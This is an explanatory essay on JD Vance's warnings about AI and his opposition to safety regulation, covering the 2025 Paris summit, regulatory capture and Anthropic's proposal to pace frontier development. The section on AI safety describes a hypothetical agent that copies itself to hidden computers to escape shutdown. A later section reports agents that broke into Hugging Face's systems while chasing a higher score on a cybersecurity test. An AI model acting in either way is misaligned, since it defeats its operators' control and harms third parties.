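# JD Vance on the dangers of AI and his opposition to regulating it

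## Who Vance is and what the dispute is about

JD Vance, vice president of the United States since January 2025, has told foreign governments and technology investors that worry about safety must not hold artificial intelligence (AI) back. He has also warned Americans that AI could turn them into wage slaves and that its makers want to control what people read. Despite these warnings, he still opposes regulation. In September 2026 he rejected calls to slow AI development and described the AI companies' own requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*).

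Vance grew up in Middletown, Ohio, served in the Marine Corps, which sent him to Iraq in 2005, and studied law at Yale. His memoir *Hillbilly Elegy* (2016), about his family and the declining steel town he came from, made him famous. He worked as a venture investor, for a time at a firm of the Silicon Valley financier Peter Thiel, and won a US Senate seat in Ohio in 2022. Donald Trump chose him as running mate in July 2024. A profile that year by Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes him as Protestant at first, then an atheist in early adulthood, briefly a libertarian, secular in outlook at Yale and at a corporate law firm, and finally a Catholic. His politics changed about as much. In 2016 he voted for a third-party candidate, and he once called Trump a "moral disaster". He is now considering a presidential campaign in 2028 but has said he may not run, according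 to *Vance tells Republicans to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. His party lost heavily in the midterm elections of November 2026. His chance of the nomination on the betting market Kalshi then fell from roughly 50% to 32%, according to the Washington Times, as cited in Semblen's news digest *Vance speaks at Samford University in Alabama*.

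Welch found that one conviction underlies most of Vance's positions. Vance sees China as the biggest threat to the United States and thinks a country that stops making things also becomes weak in war. These views give him an obvious reason to fear falling behind in AI, which may matter to both manufacturing and the military. Vance also distrusts large technology companies. Before he became vice president, he called for breaking up Google and complained of what he saw as collusion between Silicon Valley and the Chinese Communist Party to suppress Americans' political speech. Yet he favoured looser rules for AI and supported open-source models, which anyone can download and run.

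### What people mean by AI safety

AI safety means work and rules meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. The work includes research, such as testing a model before release to learn whether it would help someone build a weapon. The rules might require companies to report their test results, or let the government hold back a model that fails. Most of the political argument concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) and the companies that build it.

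Misuse is the simplest danger to picture. For example, a criminal who couldn't write a program to lock up a hospital's records gets a chatbot to write it. The chatbot works as its makers built it, and the harm comes from the person giving the instructions. People can guard against this without deciding whether machines might have aims of their own. A company can train its models to refuse such requests and watch for suspicious accounts, and hospitals can improve their defences.

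Loss of control refers to situations in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can no longer correct or stop them. For example, a company might give a project to an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself. The agent works out that its operators plan to shut it down before the project is done, so it copies itself to computers they don't know about and keeps working, though nobody wanted this to happen. The operators would find and delete the copies of a weak system, but the fear is about systems too capable for that. The extreme form is existential risk, which here means the risk that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends humanity's control of its future. People outside AI research have long discussed this idea too. In September 2026, *AI Tells Future Self to Break Free from Humans* (2026), from the Christian broadcaster CBN News, put the story in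 its title and a warning from Vance about a "Frankenstein" under a single headline.

AI can also harm society without anyone committing a crime or any system malfunctioning. An insurer might replace its claims staff with software, with the savings going to shareholders and the staff ending up in worse-paid jobs. A lonely teenager might spend every evening with a chatbot and stop seeing friends. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether such harms are part of their field. A government could require every frontier company to test its models for weapons knowledge and escape attempts without addressing either case.

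Many of Vance's warnings about AI concern society and wealth. *J.D. Vance, Ownership Advocate* (Hand, 2026) quotes at length his remarks from July 2026, in which he approved of the wealth that AI would create and called its distribution "the fundamental challenge of AI". A researcher mainly worried about losing control of AI would not say that. Vance and such a researcher can both call AI dangerous but mean different things, and a rule that addresses one concern may do nothing about the other.

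Some of Vance's concerns don't fit neatly into one of the three categories. At Samford University in Alabama on 1 December 2026, he complained that the people who build the leading models are secular and progressive and will put their worldview into every answer, as Webindia123 reported in *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). That could count as misuse by the companies or as harm to society. AI in war is also hard to classify, because an air force that lets software choose targets might kill civilians either because a commander misused the software or because he could no longer overrule it. Vance told graduates of the Air Force Academy in May 2026 to use technology but "never submit to it", as The Daily Signal reported in *Vance Echoes Pope Leo's Message on AI in AF Commencement Address* (2026).

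In the technical literature, "superintelligence" means AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental work. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has also used the word, often shortened to SI, as its name for AI in general. When Vance spoke at Samford of the creators of "virtually every powerful SI model", he meant the companies behind today's chatbots. His use of the term is therefore not evidence that he expects machines to surpass humans.

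### The summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Governments began to meet about these dangers in November 2023, when Britain invited ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park. Britain wanted rival powers to agree that frontier AI posed a shared danger. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test such models.

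The second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, turned from the danger to what companies would do about it. Sixteen companies promised that by the next summit they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The promises were voluntary, and no government could fine a company for breaking them.

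Governments had started this series of summits for the sake of safety, but it was already drifting toward growth when Vance came to Paris in February 2025 to argue against excessive regulation. France called the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of the programme to investment and access. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced that a European initiative had reached 200 billion euros of AI investment, and President Emmanuel Macron said of Europe, "We're in the race". The closing declaration still asked for AI to be safe and trustworthy, alongside human rights, linguistic diversity and a smaller digital divide. More than 60 countries signed it, including China, but the United States did not, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Some at the summit still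 worried about safety. Pierre Vandier, a French admiral who commands part of NATO, said there that people would one day have to find ways to control AI "or else we will lose control of everything".

### What a vice president can and cannot do

The US Constitution gives the vice president very little to do. He presides over the Senate, votes there only to break a tie, and takes over if the president dies or leaves office early. Harry Truman, who held the office before he became president, thought it "about as useful as a cow's fifth teat", a line Welch quotes. No agency that deals with AI answers to the vice president. The president signs executive orders, and Congress writes the laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so Vance will preside over a Senate his party does not run.

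The rest of a vice president's influence depends on the president's trust, and the public seldom sees it. Welch recalls hearing John Bolton, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, describe how Trump would storm out of important meetings. About an hour later, Mike Pence, then vice president, would knock on Bolton's door to say he had changed Trump's mind. Welch expected Vance to be most useful for this kind of private persuasion, more than for policy. If Vance argues with Trump about AI in private, outsiders may not learn of it for years.

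Vance has a strong reason not to contradict Trump openly on AI. In mid-September 2026, Trump called recent concerns about AI risk a "hoax" and said efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a "hoax"*. Trump cannot dismiss an elected vice president as he can a cabinet secretary, but Vance would probably need his endorsement to win the Republican nomination, as the Associated Press noted.

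Vance's words can still influence people who have to guess what Washington will do next. A commentary from London Business School credits the Paris speech with quick results abroad. The British government signalled that it might change its law on harmful online content if the law got in the way of a trade deal. Britain's AI Safety Institute, the first such body in the world, was to be renamed and concentrate on risks "with security implications". The commentary also treats a meeting between China's president, Xi Jinping, and leading entrepreneurs on 17 February, six days after the speech, as a response to it. The evidence for these effects is mostly timing. Britain had a motive to listen because it had a trade deal to protect, but officials rarely redesign an institute in a few days and had probably begun earlier. The evidence is weaker for China, because Xi had his own reasons to court technology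 founders just after the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot had attracted worldwide attention.

What Vance says also matters because he may become president. Companies, foreign ministries and Republican candidates have reason to study his statements now, regardless of how much he can do about AI as vice president.

### His main statements, 2024 to 2026

Roll Call (2025) transcribed the Paris speech, and The American Presidency Project, a university archive, has the text of his speech to technology investors in Washington a month later. Most of his other remarks on AI became public through interviews and news reports.

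| Date | Setting | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Senate hearing, four days before Trump chose him as running mate | Large technology companies' calls for AI regulation |
| 11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | AI's promise and the cost of regulation |
| 18 March 2025 | American Dynamism Summit, Washington | AI and workers |
| May 2025 | Interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat | The scenario AI 2027 and a possible pause |
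| May 2026 | Air Force Academy graduation | AI in war |
| July 2026 | Interview | Wealth from AI and Catholic teaching on the economy |
| Reported 2 September 2026 | Bryce Crawford's Christian podcast | AI, faith and marriage |
| Reported 15 to 18 September 2026 | Public remarks | Calls to slow AI, companies' requests for regulation, "Frankenstein" |
| 1 December 2026 | Samford University, Alabama | Inequality, free speech and who controls AI |

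Over these two and a half years, Vance's statements go from being mostly about rules and economic growth to also covering war, religion, wealth and speech in 2026. He may have changed his mind about other things, but he seems to have kept worrying that the companies talking loudest about AI's dangers would gain most from hurried regulation. He raised this at the Senate hearing in July 2024, and his "Trojan horse" remark of September 2026 makes much the same point.

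### Believing in the danger and opposing the rules

Can someone believe AI is dangerous and still oppose regulating it, and is that what Vance does?

A person can consistently believe that AI is dangerous and oppose regulating it. The danger justifies regulation only if the rules a real government would pass reduce the danger and do more good than harm. Many people doubt this. Some expect big companies to shape the rules to their own advantage, which economists call regulatory capture. Others expect China to take the lead while American companies wait for permits, or fear a government with new powers over software more than they fear the software. People who argue this way still need to explain what else would reduce the particular danger in question. Competition between companies might spread the wealth from AI more widely, but it is hard to see how it would stop a system that its makers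 cannot switch off.

It is harder to tell whether this describes Vance, partly because he does not oppose every law about AI. At Samford he asked Congress to write free-speech protections for the AI era and predicted that, if it did not, the next Democratic president would bring "the worst censorship problem in 250 years of American history", as Semblen quotes him. According to *Вэнс предупредил, что ИИ может превратить американцев в "наемных рабов"* (2026), from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, he also said that the outcome of the whole transformation depends on whose interests government regulation serves. This is a brief Russian paraphrase and therefore weak evidence. If it is accurate, though, he thinks regulation will decide the outcome and objects to the people he expects to write it. He firmly opposes the safety rules that frontier AI companies request and any deliberate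 slowing of the technology.

Observers have disagreed about Vance since before he took office. In 2024 the New York Times pointed to an apparent contradiction between his wish for light rules on AI and his wish to break up Google. Welch thought the puzzle came from journalists who never talked to anyone right of centre, since distrust of Big Tech can explain both wishes. Vance feared that AI rules would entrench the companies he wanted to weaken. Axios, in *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026), found his tone in the podcast interview different from the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation and data centres. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, calls his scepticism an act that other Republicans could copy as they look beyond Trump. A sincere sceptic who distrusts the AI companies and an ambitious politician who wants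 both their money and their critics' votes could give much the same speeches. They would be more likely to act differently when they had something to lose, such as when deciding whether to back a rule that both the companies and the president opposed.

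## What Vance argued in Paris in February 2025

Vance gave his first foreign address as vice president on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in the Grand Palais in Paris. The summit drew more than 1,000 people, including several dozen heads of state, whereas Britain had limited the Bletchley meeting to about 100, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. In the roughly fifteen-minute speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety, "the title of the conference a couple of years ago".

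### The four points

Vance began by saying that he wanted American AI to remain the "gold standard" and the United States to be the partner that other countries chose. He said the administration would make sure that companies built the most powerful systems in the United States, on chips designed and made there. That was still largely an aim, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all of the most advanced chips at the time. Vance added that America wanted to work with everyone in the room, but that trust required international rules that helped people create AI and did not "strangle" it.

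His second point was that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He credited America's open regulatory environment with its lead, and said the United States would probably receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028. He cited two European laws as examples of the burden of heavier rules. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms deal with illegal and harmful content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data. Vance said the GDPR left small firms with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users. He also warned governments considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies that America "cannot and will not accept that".

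Third, he said AI must stay free from ideological bias. He recalled image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women, apparently a reference to pictures that Google's Gemini had produced a year earlier. He promised that the administration would ensure that American AI systems were free of such bias and never restricted citizens' free speech. This promise fits awkwardly with his objection, elsewhere in the speech, to governments deciding what counts as misinformation, because keeping it would require the government to decide what counts as bias. He did not say who would make that decision or how they would make it.

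In his last point, Vance promised that AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them. Elsewhere in the speech, he accused large incumbents of asking for safety rules for their own benefit.

### The case for building first

About halfway through the speech, Vance complained that too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids just when the AI industry needed more of it. He ended the passage with his famous line that the future of AI "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. The line is partly about energy policy, but it can't be only about that, because he had opened the speech by contrasting opportunity with the "safety" in the Bletchley summit's name.

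He never laid out his reasoning step by step, but a listener could put it together roughly like this:

1. AI is above all an opportunity, comparable to the steam engine.
2. Early rules would stop people from taking the risks that progress needs.
3. Rival states will not wait while democracies hesitate.
4. Governments should therefore build first, and most worries about safety should not hold them up.

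Many of Vance's critics accept that the opportunity is enormous. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Peter Wildeford, an AI analyst and forecaster who wants more attention to AI's risks, thought the comparison with steam too modest. In a statement after the summit, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predicted something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027. He concluded that governments should treat the risks as more urgent. AI that can do the work of brilliant biologists could help to create diseases as well as cure them. We therefore can't judge from the size of the opportunity whether safety can wait. Vance also needed to show that the dangers were small, distant or easy to fix later, and he didn't try to in Paris.

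Vance's evidence that early rules would stifle AI came from privacy and content laws. He never mentioned the AI Act, the European law written specifically for AI. Privacy and content laws do burden small firms, and Wildeford agreed that Europe regulates technology too heavily. But the cost of handling personal data under the GDPR is a poor guide to the cost of testing a frontier model for weapons knowledge before release. The testing cost would fall on the handful of companies rich enough to train such a model. Miles Brundage, who had left OpenAI partly to be taken more seriously on policy, shared some of Vance's dislike of bureaucratic processes and broad rules in *Emergency blog post*, a close reading of the speech. He thought the code of practice under the AI Act was turning out fairly reasonable, though.

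America's lead in investment may have causes besides light regulation, such as its deep capital markets and the size of its cloud companies. France was subject to every European law that Vance complained about, yet it announced commitments of 109 billion euros during the summit. This doesn't show that the laws did no harm. Wildeford pointed out that it was unclear how many years the French money would be spread over, while the big American cloud companies were spending about $100 billion a year.

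The history of the steam engine partly supports building first and regulating later. Congress passed safety laws for steamboats in 1838 and 1852, after boiler explosions had killed many passengers, and steam power went on spreading. The same order would work for AI only if people could recover from the early disasters. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, argued that most technologies "fail in survivable ways". He wanted governments to press ahead with fusion, gene editing and space travel but to leave superintelligence until people understood it better. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a furious attack on the speech.

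Vance said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he warned against their cheap, subsidised technology. He never stated the premise that China would overtake a West that slowed down, but his listeners could easily infer it. DeepSeek had released a free reasoning model the month before, and shares in the American chip designer Nvidia had fallen 17%, as Hallam (2025) recalled in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* for the German broadcaster DW.

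The rivalry with China is real, and Amodei also wanted democracies to stay ahead. But if rivals steal American AI, building it faster may speed them up too. Brundage welcomed Vance's promise to protect AI and chips from theft, and noted that secure chips and data centres take a long time to develop. He expected the promise to depend on details such as the security requirements in federal contracts. So even the race with China gives the government a reason to place some demands on AI companies.

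China's behaviour at the summit is hard to interpret. It signed the declaration and announced a new body as its answer to the Western safety institutes. Wildeford described this body as a consortium of eight existing institutions. The declaration was not binding, so none of this shows that China would slow down, but it does suggest that Chinese officials saw some value in joining the discussion about safety.

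Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion presents a choice between building and safety that governments often don't face. Testing a model in San Francisco doesn't delay a power plant in Ohio. According to Brundage, an executive order from late in Joe Biden's presidency had linked energy and security in the permits for new data centres. Building and safety do conflict when a rule would delay the models themselves, but Vance did not discuss any particular rule of that kind.

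### Lafayette's sword

At the end of the speech, Vance talked about a sword he had held the day before. It had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. Such weapons, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. He compared the sword with AI and argued that if countries held back on things that "could be conceived of as dangerous", they would endanger the whole project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

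By comparing AI to a weapon, Vance conceded, rather grudgingly, that it might be dangerous. He also attributed the danger to whoever holds the weapon, which helps explain how he could dismiss safety and still spend almost two minutes on authoritarian states. He accused them of using AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech. He said the administration would block such efforts, protect American technology from "theft and misuse", and keep adversaries from obtaining AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Keeping dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them is AI safety work in the ordinary sense, though Vance did not call it that.

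A sword is a poor model for AI escaping human control, however, because it does nothing unless someone picks it up and cannot resist being put down. Someone who fears that advanced AI will pursue goals of its own would not feel much safer knowing that Americans had built it. Vance did not answer this fear in Paris, and his comparison leaves it out.

Vance qualified his argument just after the Lafayette story. None of this meant that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he said, "but focus matters". Supporters and critics treated this sentence differently. Wesley Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted it approvingly in the conservative Daily Signal, while thezvi quoted the Lafayette passage and stopped just before it. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Vance had said "pro-growth AI policies" should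 take priority over safety. That fairly summarizes his argument, but no sentence in the transcript ranks the two so bluntly. The qualification deserves some weight, though not much, because it is one sentence out of 95 and he did not say which safety concerns would remain.

### Which safety he was attacking

Vance used the word "safety" for several different things. When he attacked the Digital Services Act, he said he wanted the internet to be a "safe place", and distinguished between protecting a child from a predator and keeping an adult from seeing an opinion that a government thinks is false. He also used "safety regulation" to mean whatever rules large incumbents were requesting. He declined to discuss AI safety in the sense used at the earlier conference, which included both misuse and loss of control.

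These meanings are easy to separate. Someone can believe that European content rules amount to censorship and still want a laboratory to check whether a new model would help a terrorist make a virus. Vance moved from one meaning to another, and so let the unpopularity of content moderation count against work on catastrophic risk, which he never argued against directly.

The vagueness of the term made this easier. Mark MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that policymakers adopted it because it was "malleable". They could use it to cover cyberattacks and disinformation, and also to placate people who feared human extinction. People could welcome the change of subject without wanting less regulation. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers existential risk a distraction and was glad that the summit had largely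 ignored it, but he wanted governments to keep testing models for the ability to help with biological weapons, hacking and disinformation. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green also welcomed the move away from talk of existential threats, but called the summit a missed opportunity for global governance.

Brundage offered the most generous plausible reading of Vance. He ruled out the risks that Vance had played down and inferred that Vance might accept very light rules, aimed at the most extreme dangers and protected from capture by big companies. He admitted that this meant reading between the lines. thezvi concluded that Vance was against taking any precautions at all, which goes too far, given the qualification and the promises about theft and misuse. But Brundage's reading relies on what Vance left out. Vance may have left out extreme risks because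 he thought they needed separate treatment, or because he wasn't thinking about them.

Vance did not mention the first International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts had published a week before the summit, or the extreme risks it covered. The 298-page review of the evidence, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covered AI's possible role in hacking and biological attacks, and the possibility that systems might permanently escape human oversight. France had also given the report little prominence and, as Wildeford complained, left it to a side event.

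### The declaration and the two refusals

France and India, the summit's hosts, released the closing declaration on the day of the speech. Published lists of its signatories differ. The copy on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The French presidency's release, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), adds organisations such as the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face, lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI.

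The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' voluntary commitments, but said nothing specific about weapons or loss of control. The Bletchley declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control". The only risk the signatories promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", broadly the risk from false and misleading information. Vance had just told them he regarded government action against misinformation as a threat to free speech.

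Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign. Wildeford noticed that Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines, which had signed at Bletchley, were also missing from the signatories, but they attracted much less attention.

Explaining Britain's refusal, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, found it hard to say what the government could disagree with in the text. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk whom thezvi quotes, thought Britain simply didn't want to annoy the Americans. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggested that the refusal could show a willingness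 to defend what began at Bletchley. Britain's stated objection is consistent with its continued work on testing models, but it may also have wanted to please Trump.

The American government did not explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette, a British legal magazine. CSIS wrote that the Americans reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Other accounts took their explanation from Vance's speech, but he never mentioned the declaration in it.

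Ó hÉigeartaigh made the stronger claim that the Americans had ordered that the text not mention existential risk, the environmental cost of AI or the United Nations. The published version only partly fits this. It doesn't mention existential risk, but it cites UN General Assembly resolutions and welcomes an observatory to study AI's energy use. The Americans may have asked for all three omissions and obtained one. But France had its own reasons to keep extinction out of a summit designed to attract investors.

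### Applause and alarm

The refusals divided people in unexpected ways. Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain had not signed, because he thought the statement offered platitudes about inclusion and ignored the most serious dangers. thezvi agreed with refusing but thought the Americans had done it for the wrong reasons. MacCarthy, who wanted governments to stop talking about existential risk, regretted the refusals because he believed American and British signatures would have helped to sideline the subject permanently.

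Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen spoke and missed Emmanuel Macron's closing address, though he met both of them separately. They disagreed with him less than his tone suggested. Macron also wanted to cut red tape, and von der Leyen promised fewer bureaucratic hurdles. CSIS judged that Vance and Macron agreed on shifting attention from AI's risks to its opportunities, and Vance had praised the "deregulatory flavor" of the conference. But Macron also said, "We need these rules for AI to move forward," and insisted that people would reject AI if they could not trust it.

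Vance's American supporters were mostly pleased about the change in direction. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without first asking the government. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, Michael Richards (2025) welcomed a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety problem. As evidence that other countries were following, he noted that Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the institute was still to work on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks.

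Safety researchers mainly criticised the summit as a whole. Bengio said it had missed an opportunity to face the risks of frontier models realistically. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. His organisation had urged countries not to sign the declaration.

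The heads of AI companies were more careful. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the discussions useful and said such meetings were critical for embracing AI's opportunities while reducing its risks. Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and autonomous behaviour. Vance had just urged governments to be suspicious of safety requests from large companies, and the transparency rules Amodei wanted would cover his own company.

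Amodei was blunter later, on the podcast Hard Fork. He warned public officials and company leaders to be careful what they said, because people would look back on it in 2026 and 2027, and he predicted that some people at the conference would "look like fools". Reece (2025), a blogger who admired the interview, quotes the passage. Amodei does not name Vance or anyone else in it.

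## The argument that safety rules serve the big AI companies

Well before he became vice president, Vance distrusted technology executives who asked for regulation. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy on 11 July 2024, when he was a senator, he thought the committee should take seriously the danger that more believable chatbots could make it easier for predators to prey on children. But he feared that Congress would respond with rules that "entrench the tech incumbents", according to the official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-732*. He said chief executives of large companies often came to talk about "terrible safety dangers" and to ask for regulation as quickly as possible. If Congress acted "under duress" from them, he expected the companies to benefit and consumers to lose out. Axios (2024) reported his doubts the same day and called him a leading contender to be Trump's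 running mate.

Vance questioned only Morgan Reed of the App Association, a trade group for app developers, and Reed agreed with him. Reed had told another senator that in a small business the chief compliance officer was probably also the "chief dishwasher". But Reed wasn't against regulation. He asked several times for a comprehensive federal privacy law, and he wanted the government to use existing laws to address specific harms. He is also an awkward witness against big companies, because his association acknowledged in 2022 that more than half of its money came from Apple.

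Other Republicans made the same argument. Eric Schmitt of Missouri, who spoke right after Vance, said big technology companies supported sweeping rules because only they could comply with them. He accused the companies of an "unholy alliance" with the Biden administration.

### Google and open models

Vance's complaint about AI rules grew out of an older quarrel with Google. In 2021 he filed a brief supporting the Ohio attorney general's lawsuit to have Google declared a public utility, Roll Call reported. He later praised Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Biden and whom many Republicans disliked for her campaign against technology monopolies. After Google's Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, he called Google "one of the most dangerous companies in the world", according to Fox Business' *Ohio senator demands Google 'breakup' amid Gemini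 debacle*. He and two other Republican senators also wrote to Google demanding answers about the model, according to *Lummis, Lee and Vance Demand Answers from Google Over Woke Gemini AI*, published by Senator Lummis's office.

Open-source models appealed to him for related reasons. If anyone can download and alter a model, no single company controls its output. When Trump chose Vance that month, supporters of open models celebrated on X. One of them credited him with the sentence "The solution is open source", which VentureBeat could not verify. It isn't in the transcript of his questions at the hearing, though it may come from one of his posts.

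In these years he seems to have seen AI mainly as a question of market power and political bias. He raised both concerns in Paris, where he told governments to ask who would benefit when a huge incumbent requested safety rules. He also promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech" and everyone else on a level playing field. The newsletter From the New World quoted that passage with approval.

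### How regulatory capture works

Vance was warning of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials who write technical rules need advice from people who understand the technology, and most of those people work for the companies.

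The simplest way for a rule to favour big companies is to impose a fixed cost. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run certain tests and employ certain staff, which costs $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. The figures below are invented, and both companies make a profit of 10% of revenue before the law takes effect.

| Invented figures, $ million a year | Large developer | Small developer |
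|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10,000 | 40 |
| Profit before the law | 1,000 | 4 |
| Cost of complying | 20 | 20 |
| Profit or loss after the law | 980 | −16 |

The cost hardly affects the large developer, while the small one closes or sells itself. But the large developer still loses $20 million. If it takes over all of the small one's customers at the same rate of profit, it earns back only $4 million, so it would have to take over the customers of five such rivals to break even. The law therefore leaves the large developer better off only if it faces many small competitors, or one that would have grown into a serious threat.

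Licences can do more harm to competition because they can keep a newcomer out altogether. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. At the 2024 hearing, Reed said it would be no surprise if the companies that obtained such licences were those worth trillions of dollars. Even a fair licensing office takes time to decide, and a start-up with no other income can run out of money while waiting.

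A law can also favour one company by requiring that company's methods. If a law prescribes a test that one company already runs, that company pays nothing extra, while its competitors must rebuild their procedures even if theirs were just as safe. This advantage is harder to spot than one created by a licence, because a company that has thought hard about safety will naturally recommend what it already does.

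### Amodei's three steps

The companies' requests became much more urgent in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had made OpenAI pause its own training, and he told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The headline's dilemma is that each lab might prefer to slow down but fears that the others would not.

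On 12 September, according to Chen (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*, Dario Amodei published his answer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a similar group of agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

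1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
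3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training models. He also said that Anthropic had been accused of regulatory capture before because it supported regulation.

Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, both responded favourably, Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the idea, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*. The companies had sounded further apart three months earlier, in June. Anthropic said then that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, while OpenAI stressed that democratic governments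 must set the rules, not companies acting alone, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### The "Trojan horse" remark

When reporters asked Vance about this in Kansas on 14 September, he said he felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were "begging the government to regulate them", and that it felt "a little bit like a Trojan horse". The fullest account, IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026), notes that he named no company and did not say what he thought any of them hoped to gain. In the Korean newspaper Herald Economy's *미 밴스 부통령 “AI 업계의 규제강화 요구, 트로이 목마 같아”* (2026), the reporter took him to mean that new rules would make it harder for others to enter the market. That is probably right, since he told the Senate the same thing in 2024, but it is an inference.

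Vance was milder in the rest of the exchange than the famous phrase suggests. He agreed that AI had risks and said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly" while staying ahead of China. Trump was calling such concerns a hoax that same week.

### Does self-interest discredit a rule?

A company can profit from a good rule. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It expected to profit from selling the substitutes. The limits were still a good idea, and the ozone layer is recovering. In his 2024 statement Vance treated helping incumbents and helping consumers as opposites, but a rule can help both or neither. If a company stands to gain from a rule, legislators should read it more carefully, but the gain alone doesn't show that the rule is bad.

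People who make this argument can find some support in Amodei's proposals. Anthropic had already agreed to host outside evaluators and wanted its competitors to do the same, which fits the worry about rules built on one company's methods. The advantage to Anthropic looks small, though, because every frontier company can afford a team of evaluators and Anthropic would be letting outsiders watch its own training too. An agreement with China might spare American companies some foreign competition, but it would do little to protect them from American start-ups.

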